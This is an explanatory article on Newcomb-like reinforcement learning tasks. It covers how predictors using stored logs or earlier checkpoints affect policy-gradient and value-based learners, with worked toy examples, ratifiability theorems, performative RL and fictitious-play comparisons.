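# Predicting an AI agent from its stored behaviour or earlier checkpoints in Newcomb-like training

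## Newcomb's problem in training and why a predictor would use stored behaviour

In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory, a player's payoff depends on an earlier prediction of the player's choice. The player can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or take both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. A Newcomb-like training environment makes a machine-learning agent the player and repeats the choice many times. The predictor needs information about the agent, which could come from a record of the agent's earlier behaviour or a saved copy of the agent from earlier in training.

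The physicist William Newcomb stated the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford (2010) recount in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that he discussed it at length with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide about evenly over what it is. Two-boxers point out that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, while one-boxers point to the fact that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

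A theory of rational choice supports each side. Causal decision theory ranks acts by expected utility, using probabilities that Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defines as capturing the agent's beliefs about the causal structure of the world. It recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what the predictor has already put in the box. Evidential decision theory instead uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. It recommends one-boxing because one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full.

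### The repeated task

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, scoring the result with a numerical reward, and adjusting the agent's parameters so that actions that scored well become more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, which may be random. In this task, a single number p, the probability of one-boxing, describes the policy. In each round, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent chooses without seeing inside. The reward is M if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, plus K if the agent takes both boxes. Training may then update the parameters before the next round.

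The examples use two sets of payoffs. The classic payoffs are M = $1,000,000 and K = $1,000. The small payoffs, M = 10 and K = 5, come from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which uses the task to illustrate Newcomblike decision processes, a wider class of problems in which rewards depend directly on the policy.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
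|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M: 10 or $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | M + K: 15 or $1,001,000 | K: 5 or $1,000 |

The ratio of K to M affects how quickly a learner can detect the advantage of two-boxing within a round. If the opaque box is full in 80 per cent of rounds, at random, its contents vary with a standard deviation of 4 under the small payoffs. That is less than the 5 in the transparent box, so the advantage becomes detectable after a few dozen rounds. Under the classic payoffs, the standard deviation is $400,000 and the advantage is $1,000, so detecting it might take hundreds of thousands of rounds.

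In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor guesses the agent's act with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues instead let the predictor respond to the agent's policy, so the probability that the opaque box is full equals the policy's probability of taking only that box. They do this because an AI system can choose pseudo-randomly, in which case nobody can foresee the particular choice, but anyone with the system's source code can work out the probability of each option.

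### The regress

The obvious way to predict an agent is to run it. Bell and colleagues note that sampling always gives an estimate of an agent's action probabilities, even when extracting the exact values from its code is infeasible. This works for an agent that simply maps an observation to an action, because the environment can call the policy one extra time and read the output. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, propose training video-game characters this way. Their environment computes what a character would have done if the player had been invisible, and subtracts a penalty if the character did anything else. They trace the idea of an environment that simulates its agent back to Newcomb's problem.

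A predictor that works by running the agent can get stuck in an infinite loop if the agent can also run the predictor. An agent that can execute code, or that has a good enough model of its environment, might try to work out what is in the box before choosing. The predictor then runs the agent, which runs the predictor, which runs the agent again, and no call ever returns. The box is never filled, and the round yields no reward. The same loop arises in game theory when each player's program runs the other's. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes player 1 simulating player 2 simulating player 1 without end, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem for agents that model each other's computations.

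One theoretical solution is the reflective oracle, a device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine A returns 1 greater than q?", even about machines that consult the same device. It answers at random where no definite answer would be consistent. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. However, machines with a reflective oracle are more powerful than ordinary randomised programs, so a training run cannot simply include one.

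Capping the computation stops the loop but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes two formal cases where the agent and predictor search for proofs about each other. In the first, the predictor searches without limit in a weak system, Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches up to a fixed proof length in a stronger system, the set theory ZFC, which can prove that the weak one is sound. The agent one-boxes and gets the million. Swapping the two search procedures gives the agent more computing power, but this seems to leave it worse off, because it two-boxes and the opaque box is empty. The agent can now work out the prediction by its own computation, and taking both boxes provably pays more whichever prediction was made. The predictor's stronger axioms let it prove in advance that the agent will two-box.

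Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that a separate regress makes Newcomb's problem impossible to understand. The player must believe that what she will do in her circumstances has been predicted, but those circumstances include that belief, so a full description of them never ends. They add that repeating the game does not help, since the regress is in the set-up. Their argument has little force against a training task, whatever its force against the thought experiment, because a few lines of code define the reward completely and the agent receives it whether or not it has any beliefs about predictors.

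### How storage ends it

Suppose that at update t the predictor uses behaviour recorded at update t − L, where L is the lag. That behaviour came from parameters shaped by earlier rewards, and those rewards depended on predictions from behaviour another L updates older. Each step back covers L updates, so the chain is finite. With t = 1,000 and L = 100, it runs through updates 900, 800 and so on, and reaches the initial policy after ten steps. The initial policy needs no prediction because the designer records its choices before any reward exists and uses those records to fill the boxes for the first L rounds.

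An agent that simulates its predictor now also gets an answer. It runs the predictor for update 1,000, which runs the agent's checkpoint (a saved copy of its parameters) from update 900, which may run its own predictor, and so on until the calls end at the initial policy. This works only if each old checkpoint faces the predictor from its own update. If an old checkpoint has tools that call the current predictor, it calls the program that is running it, and the loop returns. To prevent this, the designer can pass the old update number along with the call, or have the predictor read stored actions from a log, which involves no further calls.

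There are also practical reasons to prefer a log. Sampling a large model again takes more computation than reading a file, and the extra call can disturb the agent. Alexander and Pedersen point out that a policy that uses a pseudo-random number generator changes the generator's internal state each time it runs, so a second call may return a different action even without any training in between. They suggest giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only when the policy trains. Using recorded actions avoids this problem because the policy doesn't have to run again.

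The other way out is a simulation that stops at random. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, devised it for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies what it does. Two such programs call each other until one of them hits the ε case, which happens with probability one. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the two estimate that this takes roughly 1/ε nested calls, so about a hundred when ε is 0.01. An agent in Newcomb's problem could likewise one-box outright with probability ε, and a predictor that runs it would finish. However, the method scales badly to predictors that take several samples. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising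 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that a program that runs two simulations instead of one starts 2 − 2ε new ones per call on average, and for small ε the tree of calls may never stop growing. Their fix gives the programs a common sequence of random numbers, which places each nested call on an earlier "time step". Oesterheld likens the ε case to the first round of a repeated game and the simulated action to the opponent's last move, so random stopping recreates by simulation the kind of history that a log already holds.

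### Four predictors

Take the small payoffs and an agent whose policy currently has p = 0.6.

The simplest stored predictor copies the agent's last recorded action. If the agent one-boxed in round 41, the opaque box in round 42 holds 10. If the agent then takes both boxes, it receives 15, but the opaque box in round 43 is empty and the most it can get in that round is 5. This rule resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then repeats the other player's previous move.

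A checkpoint predictor stores parameters instead of actions. It loads the copy from update t − L, shows it the same two boxes, and samples a new action independently. Suppose the old copy one-boxed with probability 0.2 and the current policy one-boxes with probability 0.6. The box is then full with probability 0.2, so one-boxing earns 2 on average and two-boxing earns 7, and the current policy earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4 on average. A live prediction, made from the current policy with no lag, would have given it 8. The difference between the stale and the live result is M × (old p − current p), here 10 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −4. The sign changes when the policy moves the other way, so an agent that has drifted from 0.6 down to 0.2 earns 10 on average from the stale prediction and only 6 from a live one. Lag is a concern because an agent can profit from out-of-date information in this way.

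A predictor with a cache of n rollouts, each a recorded run of the agent through the task, can count how many show one-boxing. If 7 of 10 do, and the predictor fills the box with probability equal to that share, one-boxing earns 7 on average and two-boxing 12. If it instead fills the box whenever the share exceeds one half, the box is certainly full and the two actions earn 10 and 15. Under this majority rule, an agent that keeps one-boxing with probability p = 0.6 finds the box full about 63 per cent of the time with 10 rollouts and about 97 per cent of the time with 100. With 100 rollouts it averages about 11.7 a round, more than the 10 it would get by always one-boxing, so the majority rule rewards one-boxing just often enough to keep the box almost always full. The proportional rule does not reward this, and it is the default here unless a threshold is specified. If n covers the whole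 log, the share is the running average that players respond to in fictitious play, a classic model of learning in games.

A predictor that uses a moving average stores one number, m, instead of a list of rollouts. After each round it replaces m with (1 − β)m + βa, where a is 1 if the agent one-boxed and 0 if it did not, and β is a small weight. It then fills the next box with probability m. Starting from m = 0.5 with β = 0.1, a single one-boxing round raises m to 0.55, and in the next round one-boxing earns 5.5 on average and two-boxing 10.5. The lag is spread over all past rounds. An action from k rounds ago has weight β(1 − β)^(k−1), so the average age of the information is 1/β, or ten rounds here. The influence of the starting value of m shrinks every round but never reaches zero.

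In all of these rounds, two-boxing yields exactly 5 more than one-boxing, because the box is already filled when the agent chooses. If the predictor uses a log of past actions, each logged action directly changes later boxes. A checkpoint predictor uses only the agent's parameters, so a single sampled action affects later boxes only if a training update uses it to change those parameters.

### Two senses of "rewarded"

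If the policy stays fixed until the lag has passed, the box is full with probability p for any of these predictors under the proportional rule. The average reward per round is then Mp + K(1 − p), which equals K + (M − K)p. That is 5 + 5p for the small payoffs and $1,000 + $999,000p for the classic ones. With the small payoffs, always one-boxing earns 10 a round and always two-boxing earns 5, so one-boxing is rewarded in the sense that a one-boxing policy earns more over time.

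One can also mean that the learning update raises p, which is a different claim. Compare two agents that have each played for a long time, one at p = 0.8 and one at p = 0.2. The first averages 8 when it one-boxes, 13 when it two-boxes, and 9 overall. The second averages 2, 7 and 6. Comparing the agents' overall averages favours one-boxing, 9 against 6, but comparing actions within either agent's record favours two-boxing by 5. Bell and colleagues call it the key feature of the task that two-boxing yields more at any fixed policy, yet a policy's expected reward rises with its probability of one-boxing.

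How the learner assigns credit determines which comparison drives the update. Per-action credit compares the rewards of the actions taken and treats the prediction as part of the environment. Policy-level credit compares whole policies, so it credits a policy for the predictions it brings about. Most of what follows depends on this difference, because changing the lag or the learner can change how the update affects p without changing the ranking of fixed policies.

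Wolpert and Benford trace the original paradox to a related ambiguity. The one-boxer assumes that the predictor controls how predictions depend on choices, which leaves the player free to set the probability of each choice. The two-boxer assumes that the predictor controls only how likely each prediction is, and that the player chooses independently of it. Wolpert and Benford prove that these two games are incompatible for almost any level of predictive accuracy. Both descriptions fit repeated training, but on different timescales. Within a round, the stored prediction is fixed and the agent samples its action independently of it. Over many updates, the share of full boxes follows p. A learner with per-action credit that starts at p = 0.8 can therefore keep shifting toward the action that scored higher while its average reward falls from 9 toward 5.

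## What a learner scored round by round is taught by an old copy's prediction

The effect of per-action credit is easiest to work out for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. After each episode, REINFORCE changes the parameters in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. The update for an action that earned 10 is therefore twice as large as it would be if the same action had earned 5. Each episode here is a single round, so each reward counts only toward the action taken in that round.

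Let the policy have one parameter, θ, and let the agent one-box with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This logistic function turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0 the agent one-boxes half the time, and at θ = 2.2 it one-boxes about 90 per cent of the time. REINFORCE updates θ by adding the product of a learning rate η, the reward and the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action. That derivative is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing.

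### The expected update

Let f be the probability that the opaque box is full. In an independent draw, where the predictor uses its own random numbers, f is the same whichever action the agent takes. The agent one-boxes with probability p and then earns Mf on average. It two-boxes with probability 1 − p and then earns Mf + K. Per unit of learning rate, the expected change in θ is

p(1 − p) · Mf − (1 − p)p · (Mf + K) = −K · p(1 − p).

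The two Mf terms cancel, and the predictor enters the calculation only through f, so the expected update does not depend on the predictor's lag, the number of rollouts, or the choice between the proportional and majority rules. The update always points toward two-boxing, even when the lag is zero.

In the earlier example with small payoffs, the current policy has p = 0.6 and the checkpoint has p = 0.2. When the checkpoint supplies the prediction, one-boxing earns 2 on average and two-boxing earns 7. Their contributions are 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.48 and −0.4 × 0.6 × 7 = −1.68, which add up to −1.2. With a live prediction, the two actions earn 6 and 11 on average, and their contributions are 1.44 and −2.64, which also add up to −1.2.

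A single round can raise p even though the expected update lowers it. Designers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that only better-than-average actions become more likely. This reduces noise without changing the expected update. Under live prediction at p = 0.6, the average reward is 8. An agent that takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty gets 5, which is below average, so the update raises p. Rounds in which the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty outweigh this apparent penalty for predictable two-boxing, because the agent gets 0, which is further below average, and they happen 24 per cent of the time rather than 16. The combinations with a full box also favour two-boxing, and all four together give −1.2 as before.

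The cancellation depends on the predictor and the agent drawing independently. If they used the same random numbers, the prediction could match the particular action, and f would differ between the two actions.

### What the update leaves out

Under live prediction, a policy's true value is K + (M − K)p, so its slope in p is M − K. Since p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the slope in θ is (M − K) · p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 with the small payoffs, this slope is +1.2 and REINFORCE's expected update is −1.2. The sizes match only because K is half of M in the small payoffs. With the classic payoffs, the true slope is about +240,000 and the expected update is −240.

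REINFORCE normally follows the true gradient because of the policy-gradient theorem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's dynamics strongly affect what the agent experiences but do not contain the policy's parameters, so they drop out when we differentiate the log-probability of an episode. An agent can therefore improve its policy without a model of the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the theorem to Williams (1992) for episodic tasks and to Sutton and colleagues (2000) for the general discounted case. The proof it sketches relies on the reward and transition terms not depending on the policy's parameters, θ.

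A live predictor breaks that condition because f equals p, which depends on θ. Differentiating Mf therefore gives an extra term, M · p(1 − p), which is added to −K · p(1 − p) to get the true slope.

With a lag, the condition holds again, because updates to the current policy can't change the old copy's parameters. REINFORCE then follows the correct gradient of the current round's expected reward, which is higher for two-boxing. Two-boxing reduces reward in later rounds, once the predictor loads a copy of the updated policy, but a learner with one-round episodes doesn't attribute that loss to the earlier choice.

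In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem for environments that respond to the agent's policy, and build an algorithm on it. Their analysis covers softmax policies, and the logistic policy used here is the softmax policy for two actions. In Newcomb's problem with live prediction, a correction of this kind would supply the missing M · p(1 − p) and turn the learner toward one-boxing. With an old checkpoint, the same correction applied to a single round would be zero, because f no longer changes with the current θ, so the learner would also have to count the rewards of later rounds.

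### The reward curve under periodic refresh

Suppose the predictor uses a checkpoint with p = 0.9, and the current policy starts at the same point. The box is full with probability 0.9 until the next refresh. At first the agent earns an average of 9 + 5 × 0.1 = 9.5 per round. As training lowers p to 0.6, the average rises to 9 + 5 × 0.4 = 11. At the refresh, the predictor loads the current policy, so the box is full with probability 0.6 and the average drops to 6 + 5 × 0.4 = 8.

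One can continue this example by assuming a learning rate of 0.01 and treating the expected update as if it happened exactly, without noise. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 then takes about 233 updates. If the predictor refreshes at that interval, the next two stretches look like this:

| Stretch | Chance of a full box | p, start to end | Reward, start to end | Average reward | Average under live prediction |
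|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.60 | 9.5 to 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.13 | 8.0 to 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.06 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

An agent that stayed at p = 0.9 would have earned 9.5 throughout. The learner earns more than that in the first stretch, about the same in the second and much less in the third, after which its reward settles toward 5. Someone who watched only the reward curve within a stretch would think training was going well, because the reward rises until the refresh. p follows the same path in the last two columns of the table, so the lag has only delayed the drop in reward.

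An agent can therefore profit from an out-of-date prediction, but only by a limited amount. Suppose an agent has always one-boxed and then switches permanently to two-boxing, against a checkpoint that is always L rounds old. For the first L rounds, it gains K per round compared with continuing to one-box. After that, it loses M − K per round. With the small payoffs, both amounts are 5, so the gain is gone after another L rounds. With the classic payoffs and a lag of 1,000 rounds, the agent gains $1,000,000 in total, then loses more than that in the first two rounds after the old copy catches up. REINFORCE with one-round episodes moves toward two-boxing with either set of payoffs, whatever the lag, because its updates don't include the later losses.

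The speed of learning depends heavily on where the policy starts. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 1, because the agent hardly ever takes both boxes and so rarely gets evidence in favour of doing so. With the same learning rate and payoffs, the expected update needs about 270 steps to bring p down to 0.5 from 0.9, about 2,200 from 0.99 and about 20,000 from 0.999. A training run of a few thousand updates that begins at 0.999 would look like stable one-boxing at any lag. The drift is also 500 times slower under the classic payoffs than under the small ones if the designer rescales rewards so that M counts as 1.

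### Newcomblike decision processes and ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. Their results concern which policies such a learner can converge to, rather than the direction of a single update. They leave policy-gradient methods to future work.

The formal setting is the Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, it has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function, a bounded reward function and a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards. But its transition and reward functions depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its state and action. They must specify the result of an action even under a policy that never takes it. Newcomb's problem has one state and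 a γ of 0.

Bellman's optimality equation therefore fails here. It holds in a Markov decision process, where the value of the optimal policy equals the value of the best available action. In Newcomb's problem with the small payoffs, the optimal policy always one-boxes and is worth 10, but the best action given that policy is two-boxing, which is worth 15.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value available, given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from ratificationism, the view in decision theory that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best once you have made it. The paper treats the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. For any p, two-boxing is worth K more than one-boxing, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem.

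Theorem 2 of Bell and colleagues applies to learners that meet two conditions. The learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with a clearly lower estimated value goes to zero. Its estimates must also be accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges, they converge to the true values under the policy it reaches. If such a learner's policy converges, the policy it reaches is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The second condition is mild. They show that three common update rules (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) satisfy it when the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates, as long as rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy.

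The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learner's policy in Newcomb's problem converged to p = 0.7 with the small payoffs. The box would then be full in about 70 per cent of rounds, and the learner's estimates would approach 7 for one-boxing and 12 for two-boxing. After some point, the estimate for two-boxing would stay at least 2.5 higher. A learner that is greedy in the limit would then one-box with probability approaching zero, so p could not have converged to 0.7. The same reasoning excludes every value of p above zero, including p = 1.

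A strongly ratifiable policy can also be optimal. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal. In Newcomb's problem, however, the optimal policy is not strongly ratifiable.

Theorem 5 covers learners that stop exploring. It requires accurate estimates only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often, and it reaches a weaker conclusion, that the policy must be weakly ratifiable. This means that all the actions the policy takes have equal value. The theorem still rules out a policy that mixes one-boxing and two-boxing, since their values differ by K. But any policy that takes only one action is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing.

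One-boxing could survive if a learner tried two-boxing only in an early period, when the box was nearly always empty, and recorded a value of about 5 for it. If the learner then switched to one-boxing, recorded a value of 10 and stopped exploring, it would never correct its old estimate of two-boxing, even though two-boxing would now yield 15. One-boxing is stable here only because the learner has no recent data on two-boxing, so a small amount of renewed exploration could end it.

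Work on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying an agent changes its environment, draws a similar distinction. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced the performatively stable policy, which is optimal in the environment it induces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the performatively optimal policy, which earns the most once the environment has responded to it, and criticises earlier work for settling for the stable one. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and earns 5, while one-boxing is optimal and earns 10.

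### Extending the theorem to lagged copies

Bell and colleagues do not consider a predictor that uses an old copy, so the argument here is an extension of their paper.

A bounded lag in the predictor does not change the possible limits of the learner's policy. Suppose that the predictor's checkpoint is never more than L updates old, and that the learner's policy converges to p*. The checkpoints are earlier policies from the same sequence, so because the lag is bounded, they also converge to p*. The probability of a full box then approaches p*, and the values of the two actions approach Mp* and Mp* + K, as they would under live prediction. The rest of the proof of Theorem 2 applies unchanged and again excludes every limit except p* = 0. Theorem 5 carries over in the same way, so a learner that stops exploring can still end at p* = 1.

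For Newcomblike problems in general, the argument also requires rewards and transitions to vary continuously with the old policy. Otherwise, a small remaining difference between the checkpoint and the limit could greatly change the estimates. A predictor that fills the box in proportion to the checkpoint's p meets this requirement.

When the predictor uses recorded actions, the box's contents keep varying at random after the policy has settled, because each recorded action is a random sample. But the agent samples its next choice independently of what is in the box. Over many rounds, full boxes are therefore equally common in the rounds where the agent one-boxes and the rounds where it two-boxes, so the difference between the two estimates still approaches K.

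The argument holds as long as the predictor eventually discards every old copy, even if the lag is unbounded. For example, if the predictor at update t used the checkpoint from update t/2, the lag would grow forever, but the checkpoints would still approach the same limit as the policy. The argument doesn't cover a predictor that never refreshes. If its frozen copy one-boxes with probability 0.9, an agent that always takes both boxes earns 14 per round for as long as training lasts. In Death in Damascus, a frozen predictor also changes the policy's limit. If Death always relies on a copy that stays in Damascus with probability 0.6, the learner does best to flee to Aleppo every time, which is not ratifiable when Death responds to the current policy.

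The closest published parallel is *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024). In its framework, each round's rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy and on the previous round's rewards and transitions. If the learner keeps deploying the same policy, the environment settles into a limit that does not depend on where it started. The moving-average predictor fits this description on average, since its stored number m depends on its previous value and the latest behaviour, and it settles around p when the policy stays fixed. The paper calls a policy stable if it is a best response to its own limiting environment. By that definition, the stable policy here is to two-box, whatever the weight β on new information. The paper's convergence proofs do not transfer directly to the plain Newcomb task, because they assume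 a penalty term in the learner's objective and a limit on how strongly the environment reacts.

### Learners that never settle

Theorem 2 applies only if the policy converges, and Bell and colleagues prove and simulate cases where it does not converge. This condition matters in Newcomb's problem. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the higher estimate, except that with a small probability ε it takes the other action. Suppose ε is 0.01, the prediction is live, and each estimate is the plain average of all past rewards for that action.

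If this learner has been one-boxing, its estimate for one-boxing is about 10. When it eventually explores two-boxing, it gets 15, which raises its estimate for two-boxing above 10, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty in nearly every round. Two-boxing now yields 5, its average soon drops below 10, and the learner switches back. Each exploratory round of two-boxing leads to about one more, so the learner one-boxes in roughly 98 per cent of rounds, and its policy jumps between p = 0.99 and p = 0.01 forever. A learner that begins by two-boxing gets 5, almost always finds the box empty when it explores one-boxing, and so keeps two-boxing.

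This behaviour is compatible with theorems by Bell and colleagues about long-run action frequencies in single-state problems where exploration fades to zero. Any actions the learner keeps taking with positive frequency must give equal rewards when played all the time. Always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so the learner cannot divide its time between them in fixed proportions. The theorems allow it to one-box with a frequency that approaches 1 while exploring two-boxing forever, because two-boxing gives less than 10 once it becomes the policy.

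The example also helps reconcile Bell and colleagues' results with an apparently opposite one. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a learner that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that this procedure leads to evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing. Bell and colleagues point out that learners in such work usually assign values to whatever they choose, such as policies, whereas their own learners choose policies but assign values to actions. The ε-greedy learner falls between the two. It estimates the values of actions, but most of its one-boxing rounds come from periods when its policy was to one-box and the box was full, so its averages partly compare policies.

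A lag weakens this effect. With a lag of 100 rounds, a learner that switches to two-boxing finds full boxes for about 100 rounds and collects 15 in nearly all of them. It then needs about as many rounds at 5 to bring its average for two-boxing back to 10. When it returns to one-boxing, the old copy still two-boxes, and the empty boxes lower the learner's estimate for one-boxing too. Since the learner explores about once every 100 rounds, these episodes would take up far more than 2 per cent of the run. So lag can matter for a learner that never settles, even though it doesn't change where a learner can settle.

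Other learners cannot hover around one-boxing in this way at any lag. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies mixtures of policies, such as those a learner deploys over a whole run. He measures how much a single alternative policy would have gained by acting in each of the environments that the deployed policies induced, without affecting those environments itself. In Newcomb's problem, the best alternative policy is to two-box every time, and it would have gained K times the average p. For the ε-greedy learner under live prediction, this gain is about 4.9 per round.

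Mandal proves that a version of Hedge, an algorithm that weights each action exponentially by its accumulated reward, drives a closely related gap toward zero, however abruptly the environment responds to the policy. This task has only one state, so the two gaps are equal and the average p must also go to zero. His theorem assumes that the environment responds to the currently deployed policy, but the conclusion extends easily to old copies in this task. If Hedge is given the payoff that each action would have earned, it lowers θ by ηK every round, because two-boxing earns K more whichever copy supplied the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the small payoffs, p falls from 0.99 to 0.5 in 92 rounds, compared with about 2,200 under REINFORCE.

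## Fictitious play, self-play against past opponents, and retraining

Game theorists have long studied learners that respond to a record of past play. George Brown proposed the best-known version, fictitious play, in 1951, and game-playing systems still train against old copies of themselves for related reasons. Training against past play often leads to strong and stable play. Whether training on Newcomb's problem benefits in the same way depends on whether a predictor built from an old copy of the agent behaves like an opponent.

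### Brown's algorithm

In fictitious play, two players repeat a game, and each counts how often the other has chosen each action. The first actions are arbitrary. In every later round, each player assumes that the other will choose at random in proportion to those counts, and picks the action that does best on that assumption. Neither player considers that the other is also learning, or that an action now will change the other's counts later.

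In matching pennies, Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Suppose both start with heads, and a player who expects the same payoff from either action repeats their last one.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's record (heads–tails) | Column's record (heads–tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1–0 | 1–0 |
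| 2 | heads | tails | 2–0 | 1–1 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 3–0 | 1–2 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 3–1 | 1–3 |
| 5 | tails | tails | 3–2 | 1–4 |
| 6 | tails | tails | 3–3 | 1–5 |
| 7 | tails | tails | 3–4 | 1–6 |
| 8 | tails | heads | 3–5 | 2–6 |

Row stays on tails until round 13, switches to heads until round 31, and then plays tails until round 57. At the ends of these streaks, heads makes up 23, 68 and 37 per cent of Row's record. Each streak is only seven or eight rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a smaller share of the growing record, and the share of heads approaches one half. In the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, each player chooses heads half the time.

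Bell and colleagues list the main theorems. Fudenberg and Levine (1998) show that if fictitious play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Robinson (1951) proved that it does converge in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Miyasawa (1961) proved the same for games with two actions per player that are generic, meaning that their payoffs contain no exact coincidences. In these theorems, the shares of past actions converge, but the players may keep switching actions forever, as Row does.

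Shapley showed in 1964 that convergence can fail in larger games. In one game of this kind, Row and Column each name a number from 1 to 3. Row gets a point for naming the same number as Column, and Column gets a point for naming the number after Row's, with 1 coming after 3. Nobody loses points, so the game is not zero-sum. In equilibrium, both players name each number a third of the time. But if both start fictitious play with 1, Row's streaks of the same number last 3, 11, 31, 73 and 164 rounds, and the ratio between successive streaks settles near 2.15. Because each streak is long enough to outweigh much of what came before it, the share of each number in Row's record keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent.

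### Old copies as opponents

A system that learns a game by self-play provides its own opponent. If it trains only against its latest copy, training can go in circles. Suppose each version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns the exact best response to the version before it. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor, so the results look like steady progress. But the fourth version loses to the second, because training against scissors alone removed the player's ability to beat paper.

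Training against a mixture of all earlier versions avoids this. It amounts to fictitious play with stored copies in place of counts. Because rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, the mixture approaches one-third each of rock, paper and scissors, by Robinson's theorem.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) applied fictitious play to neural networks. Their method trains one network to respond to its opponents and another to imitate the agent's own past responses, so the second network approximates the agent's average strategy over training. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, the method approached a Nash equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. In Limit Texas Hold'em, it came close to the performance of the best superhuman programs of the time, which relied on extensive expert knowledge of poker.

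Designers must choose how often the agent plays each old copy. Sampling them equally is closest to Brown's algorithm, but it means playing many games against weak early versions. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, played about 80 per cent of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, kept a league of frozen players and sampled past opponents more often if the current agent had trouble beating them.

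### Newcomb's problem as a game with the log

To compare this with Newcomb's problem, we can give the predictor a payoff too, of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The table below shows the game with the small payoffs, with the agent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Predictor fills the opaque box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15, 0 | 5, 1 |

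A predictor that uses fictitious play applies the majority rule to the agent's whole log, filling the box when most of the logged actions are one-boxing. An agent that uses fictitious play tracks the share f of past boxes that were full, and expects 10f from one-boxing and 10f + 5 from two-boxing. It therefore takes both boxes in every round, whatever the value of f.

Suppose the designer starts the log with ten one-boxing rollouts. An agent that always two-boxes finds a full box and earns 15 in each of the first ten rounds. The log is then tied, and the agent's next action gives two-boxing a permanent majority, after which the agent earns 5 per round. Under the proportional rule, the decline is gradual. The box in round t is full with probability 10/(9 + t), so the agent earns on average 15 in round 1, 10 in round 11 and 6 in round 91. By round 27, its expected total is lower than that of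 an agent that one-boxed throughout.

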